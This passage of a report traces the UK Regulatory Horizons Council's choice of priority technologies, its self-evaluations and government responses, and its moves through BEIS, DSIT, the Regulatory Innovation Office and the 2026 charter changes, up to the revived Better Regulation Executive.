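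Fusion was less closely tied to the ranking. Electricity generation was one of the 11 groupings that BEIS's tests had added, and the Regulatory Horizons Council's *Briefing Note* (2020) explains that officials chose fusion after talking to people in the field. Members liked that few organisations were involved and that the rules were still being developed, even though the benefits might take longer to arrive.

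Medical devices were a stronger choice than health's low ranking in Steer-ED suggests, because the study left out COVID-19. The pandemic had shown that regulators could approve devices faster, and had exposed problems with sharing data and with AI systems whose algorithms keep changing.

Groupings that named drones had fallen out of the top 20 under the April weights, probably in part because Steer-ED's guidance used small drones as its example of a technology of only medium novelty. But aircraft that take off vertically or from a short runway ranked second and fourth, and the Council included the unmanned ones in its drones subject. The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates British airspace, had also held positive meetings with the Council about how it could help.

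The Council kept space technology and AI in health as options for the second tranche. In April 2021 it took up AI in healthcare, as the Regulatory Horizons Council's *RHC Newsletter April 2021* (2021) reports. It did not take up space, although space and scientific research had taken four of the top 20 places in the ranking and AI in health had taken none. Members had found it hard to see what they could add on space, according to the Council's minutes. Driver assistance was the top-ranked grouping but did not get a chapter in the briefing note on potential priorities.

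The scores gave the members a list of candidates, but they chose from it, or went outside it, by asking whether a subject was manageable, whether the timing was good and whether anyone in government wanted the advice. Steer-ED had not measured these things, and had told its scorers to ignore whether a change in regulation was feasible. That may be reasonable when estimating what reform could be worth in principle, but the Council also had to consider where it might get something done. The members' judgement added this missing information but made the choice harder for an outsider to check, because nobody had scored the final four subjects against each other on these criteria.

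### The team's own doubts

The Council's staff reviewed the exercise in the same month. They sorted their work into four categories and put both the scanning and the ranking under "Puzzles us", which was for work that had disappointed them for reasons they did not understand. The process had taken a lot of time, and they had collected more data than they used. The remedies listed in the Council's record of the review include starting with the simplest version that would work, looking at other organisations' horizon scans, and being open about any subjectivity in the method.

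Looking at other scans first might have reduced the bias towards whatever was in the news. In January 2023, the Council said in OECD OPSI's *Turning Anticipatory Regulation from Principle to Practice* that it was still refining how it selected priorities.

### The questions for each subject

On 15 October 2020 the Council agreed "exam questions" setting out what it wanted to find out about each subject. The most pressing was who should regulate STEP, the prototype fusion power plant that the UK hoped to build by 2040. The Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive already regulated fusion research, but developers needed to know whether these bodies would remain the regulators once they were building power plants. The Council also asked how the UK could move towards long-term rules for fusion that encouraged innovation.

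The Council asked how reforming the regulation of medical devices could attract international investment, encourage innovation and improve safety. It also asked how the UK should govern the products of genetic technologies so that they reached viable markets faster and brought health, environmental and economic benefits. Both questions were broad and would need narrowing later, though the government's planned consultation on precision breeding gave the work on genetic technologies an early target.

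Unmanned aircraft were the hardest subject to define, because their uses and the risks of each use varied so much. Officials had drawn up a shortlist of short-term and long-term questions with the government's policy teams, and planned to explore them further with the industry.

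## From BEIS to the Regulatory Innovation Office, 2021–2026

The Council reviewed its first four studies soon after finishing them. The Regulatory Horizons Council's *Tranche 1*, published on 11 March 2022, describes 14 one-hour interviews held between 27 September and 24 November 2021. The interviewees included policy officials from departments and regulators, a partner organisation and the Council members who had led the studies. Most of the groups listed had worked with the Council in some official capacity, and none were firms or campaigners.

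Interviewees most consistently praised the civil servants who supported the Council. They also valued the Council's independence, because having no stake in the policies it examined made its recommendations more credible. But some found it confusing that an independent body had its staff inside BEIS, and others said it was hard at first to get people to cooperate with a body they did not know.

The Council had consulted 127 stakeholders, 17 of them international, and interviewees thought it had spoken to the right people. They said the reports often led the government to bring forward its timetable for consultations. The reports did not always contain new information, and officials found them useful mainly because they pulled the evidence together and drew attention to a problem. This partly answers Osborne Clarke's doubts about the Council, because a report with nothing new in it can still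 be useful if it makes officials act sooner. But the interviewees thought it was too early to say whether the reports had changed regulation.

In December 2021 the Council's staff discussed the findings at two workshops and drew up nine actions:

1. recognise and keep existing strengths;
2. hold "pre-mortems", which consider at the start of a project everything that could go wrong;
3. stay willing to change an approach, even one that has worked before;
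4. keep encouraging support and constructive challenge within the team;
5. manage information better;
6. bring in more technical expertise, perhaps through technical advisers;
7. improve communications, particularly after a report comes out;
8. set aside time to test new approaches;
9. improve engagement with outsiders after publication.

The staff could do all nine themselves. Two of the nine dealt with what happened after publication, where most interviewees had wanted more follow-up, but none dealt with how quickly departments replied.

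### The government's responses

The government had set itself no deadline for responding to the Council's recommendations. The Council's entry for OECD OPSI, published in January 2023, reported that BEIS had accepted the recommendations on fusion and that the Council was still working with other departments on responses to its other reports. The entry seems to have been written in 2022, since it mentions reports due "by the end of the year", so it is hard to measure how long those responses had been outstanding.

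BEIS was the Council's own department, while medical devices, genetic technologies and drones were mainly the responsibility of the departments for health, the environment and transport. Four reports are too few to prove a pattern, but this is what one would expect if the Council had more influence in BEIS than elsewhere in Whitehall. The wording of the entry also suggests that the Council was helping departments prepare replies to its own advice. That may have been the practical way to get an answer, but it is slightly at odds with the Council's role as an independent adviser.

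The government's promise to publish reports promptly is harder to check, because neither the evaluation nor the OPSI entry records when the government received any of the four reports.

It is also unclear which report, if any, was the one due every 24 months. The OPSI entry lists the four studies, a cross-cutting report in 2022 on putting regulatory principles into practice, and three more studies in progress. None of these was the regular economy-wide survey that BEIS had first planned. However, the charter required only "a report" with recommendations for reform, so the Council could reasonably say it had met the requirement several times.

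Departments could legally ignore the Council's advice, and the lack of a deadline made it easy to do so without ever rejecting it. The evaluation does not record anyone complaining of this, but many of its interviewees were officials and the Council's reports were only months old. The Council saw the need to follow up its advice and, according to the OPSI entry, was setting up a framework to monitor progress on its recommendations and their impact. The government later added a deadline and made a named office answerable for implementation, which is the best evidence that it also saw a weakness.

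### The break-up of BEIS

The Council got a new chair shortly before it moved to another department. Cathryn Ross's term ended in June 2022. The UK government's *New Chair of the Regulatory Horizons Council* announced that Kwasi Kwarteng, then Business Secretary, had appointed Christopher Hodges for three years from August. Hodges, an emeritus professor of justice systems at Oxford, had been a City lawyer and advised governments, regulators and businesses on regulation.

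In February 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, divided BEIS's work among new departments for science, energy, and business and trade. The Council moved to the science department, DSIT. The July 2023 edition of the Council's charter shows that a DSIT directorate had replaced the BRE in supporting it.

General policy on regulation ended up in the Department for Business and Trade. The minutes of the Regulatory Policy Committee's November 2025 meeting (RPC, 2025) list the department's director general for competition, markets and regulatory reform and its director for regulation, but neither title includes the BRE.

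The move probably made little difference to studies of a single technology. Changing the rules on drones, for example, had always required the transport department's involvement, whichever department housed the Council. DSIT also suited a body concerned with new technology. The move mattered more for advice on how regulators in general should work, such as the cross-cutting report of 2022, which Ross had led, because officials working on the Council's reports no longer shared a unit with those responsible for the regulatory system as a whole.

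### The Regulatory Innovation Office

The government set up the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) within DSIT in October 2024 to remove regulatory obstacles to new technology. Lord Willetts, a former science minister, became its chair in March 2025. RIO's *One Year On* (2025) names four initial priorities: space, engineering biology, drones and other autonomous technology, and AI in healthcare. The Council had already studied drones, AI in medical devices, and genetic technologies (which overlap with engineering biology), but had passed over space in 2020.

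The RIO is not a regulator either. Willetts says it offers regulators advice, support, encouragement and sometimes funding. The Council had no money to give out. In 2025 the RIO awarded about £8.9 million through the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which pays for experiments by regulators and local authorities, and £3.6 million through a fund to help regulators use AI.

The RIO's first-year report drew on four problems that the Government Chief Scientific Adviser had identified in 2023: regulators' lack of capacity and skills, overlapping remits, slow adaptation to technology, and aversion to risk. It called the third problem "pacing", a word Chris Carr of the BRE had used in 2019, and gave the Council a part in solving it by helping regulators and departments understand when and how to regulate a new technology. The RIO ran its own "deep dives", a name it may have borrowed from the Council's studies,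 to remove specific barriers in its priority areas.

AI in medical devices is an example of how this could work. The Council reported on the subject and the government responded. The RIO then supported a second year of the AI Airlock, a scheme in which the medicines regulator, the MHRA, works with manufacturers on the problems of regulating such devices. By July 2026 the Airlock had funding for several years, according to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026). Alastair Denniston, an original member of the Council, also became chair of the MHRA's commission on regulating AI in healthcare.

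The RIO also credited the Council's report on quantum technologies with leading to a forum where regulators coordinate their work on these technologies. It said, without giving evidence, that the report had made the UK the first country to set out a "pro-innovation" framework for regulating them. Because the RIO chose both examples for an account of its own successes, they show that the Council's advice could lead to action, but not how often it did.

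In October 2025 the Regulatory Horizons Council formally became part of the RIO. It kept its name and its status as an independent expert committee, but it had become less open about its work. In July 2026 its web page had minutes only up to September 2024, the month before the RIO began, and a register of interests from September 2023. Members must make a full declaration every year, so the public register was well out of date.

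### The charter of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 the government published a new charter (Regulatory Horizons Council, 2026). It kept the definitions of "innovation" and "regulatory reform", the duty to consult openly and the government's promise to explain any disagreement. It also kept the requirements to give timelines for accepted recommendations and to say which commitments were new, but it changed most of the other terms.

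| Subject | Earlier charter | Charter of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work programme | The Council decides, within any limits in a public remit letter | The government sets it every year |
| Functions | Scan the horizon; prioritise innovations; identify the reforms they need; recommend priorities; monitor progress and evaluate impact | Support the RIO through the annual programme; give it ad hoc advice; identify further areas of work; recommend priorities |
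| Regular report | At least every 24 months | No requirement |
| Publication of reports | Within three months, or six if the government gives reasons | Within three months, or later if the government gives reasons |
| Government response | To every recommendation, with no deadline | To all advice and every recommendation, within three months of receipt |
| Implementation | The Council monitors the government's progress | The RIO ensures accountability for recommendations the government has accepted |
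| Status | Independent, "at arm's length from government" | Independent, subject to agreeing its work programme with the government |
| Staff | DSIT's Technology Innovation Regulation Directorate | The RIO |

The Council's biggest loss was its "complete discretion" over its work programme, methods and recommendations. In the OPSI entry, the Council had listed among the conditions for its success the independence "to set its direction and develop its recommendation free from interference". It now has much less independence to set its direction, because the subjects it studies must support the mandate of the government and the RIO. It would be hard for the Council to spend a year on a technology that ministers would rather leave alone. Its recommendations should still be its own, because the new charter describes the Council as working independently of government and requires its advice to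 be impartial.

The new charter is inconsistent about how much say the Council keeps over its work programme. Under one clause the government will "set" the programme, under another the RIO and the government will "commission" it, and under a third the Council will "agree" it with the government. The Council can refuse a programme if its agreement is required, but not if ministers set it. It can also identify work outside the programme, but the charter does not guarantee staff to carry it out.

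In practice the change may be smaller than it looks. The Council had always favoured subjects that somebody in government wanted studied, and it took commissions from the start. According to the OPSI entry, the Cabinet Office and the Deputy National Security Adviser commissioned its study of neurotechnology. Still, under the old charter the Council could turn down a commission or choose a subject nobody had asked for.

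The end of the Council's monitoring role may matter more than the end of its horizon scanning. The 2019 scan had disappointed the Council's own staff, and other parts of government also scan for new technologies. But under the earlier charter, a body outside the government's control was responsible for checking whether ministers kept their promises. The RIO, a government office, now has that job, and only for recommendations the government has accepted. It has more staff and better access than the Council's six part-time members, so it may be better at getting departments to act, but it has less reason to say publicly when they don't.

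In return, the Council gained a deadline for government responses, probably the most useful change in the charter. The deadline covers all the Council's advice, including advice outside its reports, and has no exception for delay. The period begins when the government receives the advice, so a department cannot extend it by delaying publication. However, the government weakened the related promise on publication by dropping the six-month limit. If it delays a report for good reasons, its response could fall due before the report is public. The charter sets no penalty for missing either date.

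The RIO takes on "responsibility for ensuring accountability" for implementation, but the changes themselves still depend on the departments and regulators in charge of the rules. The Council now has a specific office to ask when changes are not made.

In June 2026 the RIO's web page still described the office as scanning the horizon "through" the Regulatory Horizons Council, and in July the Council's page still listed its five old functions, including monitoring. The government may simply have neglected to update the pages, or the Council may have continued some horizon scanning under the new arrangements.

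### New members and another reorganisation

The government still wanted people skilled in foresight and horizon scanning. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Council Member Recruitment Advertisement* (2026), open from 25 June to 31 July, sought two new members. Candidates needed expertise in at least one of four areas: physical technologies such as energy and defence, economics and investment, senior regulatory work, or "futures techniques", which include foresight and horizon scanning. The department could therefore fill both places without choosing a foresight specialist.

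The advertisement listed the four functions from the new charter. Members would serve for two years at first, working one or two days a month at £380 a day. Hodges, still chair although his original three-year term had ended in August 2025, would sit on the interview panel with a government director and an independent member. Interviews were due in September, and the department expected to confirm appointments by the end of October.

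Before applications closed, the Prime Minister broke up DSIT. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published by the Cabinet Office on 22 July, announced that other departments would take over its functions. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, and telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, with responsibility for supporting new industries from research to growth.

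The Cabinet Office's fact sheet does not mention the RIO or the Council. The enlarged business department would be the obvious place for them, given its new responsibility for innovation. That would return the Council to a department responsible for business, like BEIS.

### The return of the Better Regulation Executive

By then the government was also under pressure over the general cost of regulation. In June the MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, concluded that the Treasury and the business department lacked a "robust plan" to reduce it, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

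In October, *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) proposed a new BRE at the centre of government. John Kingman is a former senior Treasury official and Shriti Vadera a former business minister. Their BRE would have an outside chair and a chief executive at the highest civil service rank, and would challenge departments' proposals from the earliest stage. They argued that departments have too little reason to limit new rules, because the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services rather than on departments' own budgets.

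Kingman and Vadera also proposed a separate UK Innovation Office with statutory powers. It would combine "existing initiatives", oversee trials of new products under modified rules, and make sure the rules were changed permanently where the trials worked. Their summary does not name the RIO or the Council, but the RIO already does much of this work without statutory powers and would presumably be among the initiatives combined. An expert committee could advise such an office, but their summary does not give one a role.

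The government's proposed Regulating for Growth Bill would allow temporary changes to rules so that firms could test products in real markets, with a clearer route from a successful trial to a permanent change. The Council had heard in November 2020 that new Acts of Parliament would be hard to obtain. If Parliament passes the bill, some of the Council's future recommendations could go to trial without a separate Act.

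Within weeks of Kingman and Vadera's paper, the Chancellor, John Healey, restored the BRE at the October Budget, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (25 November 2026). Its chair, William Sargent, also held the post from 2005 to 2009 and is now appointed until May 2028. The BRE is now a joint unit of the Treasury and the Office of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A group of ministers oversees it, including the Chancellor and the Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

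This gives the BRE a stronger position than it had in 2020 as a unit of one department, but its task is narrower in one respect. Sargent's main target is to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year, before the end of the Parliament. The government can meet that target by simplifying forms and reporting without changing the underlying rules. This would do little for a firm whose product the rules do not allow, which is the kind of problem the Council exists to find. Business Quarter's report mentions neither the Council nor the RIO.
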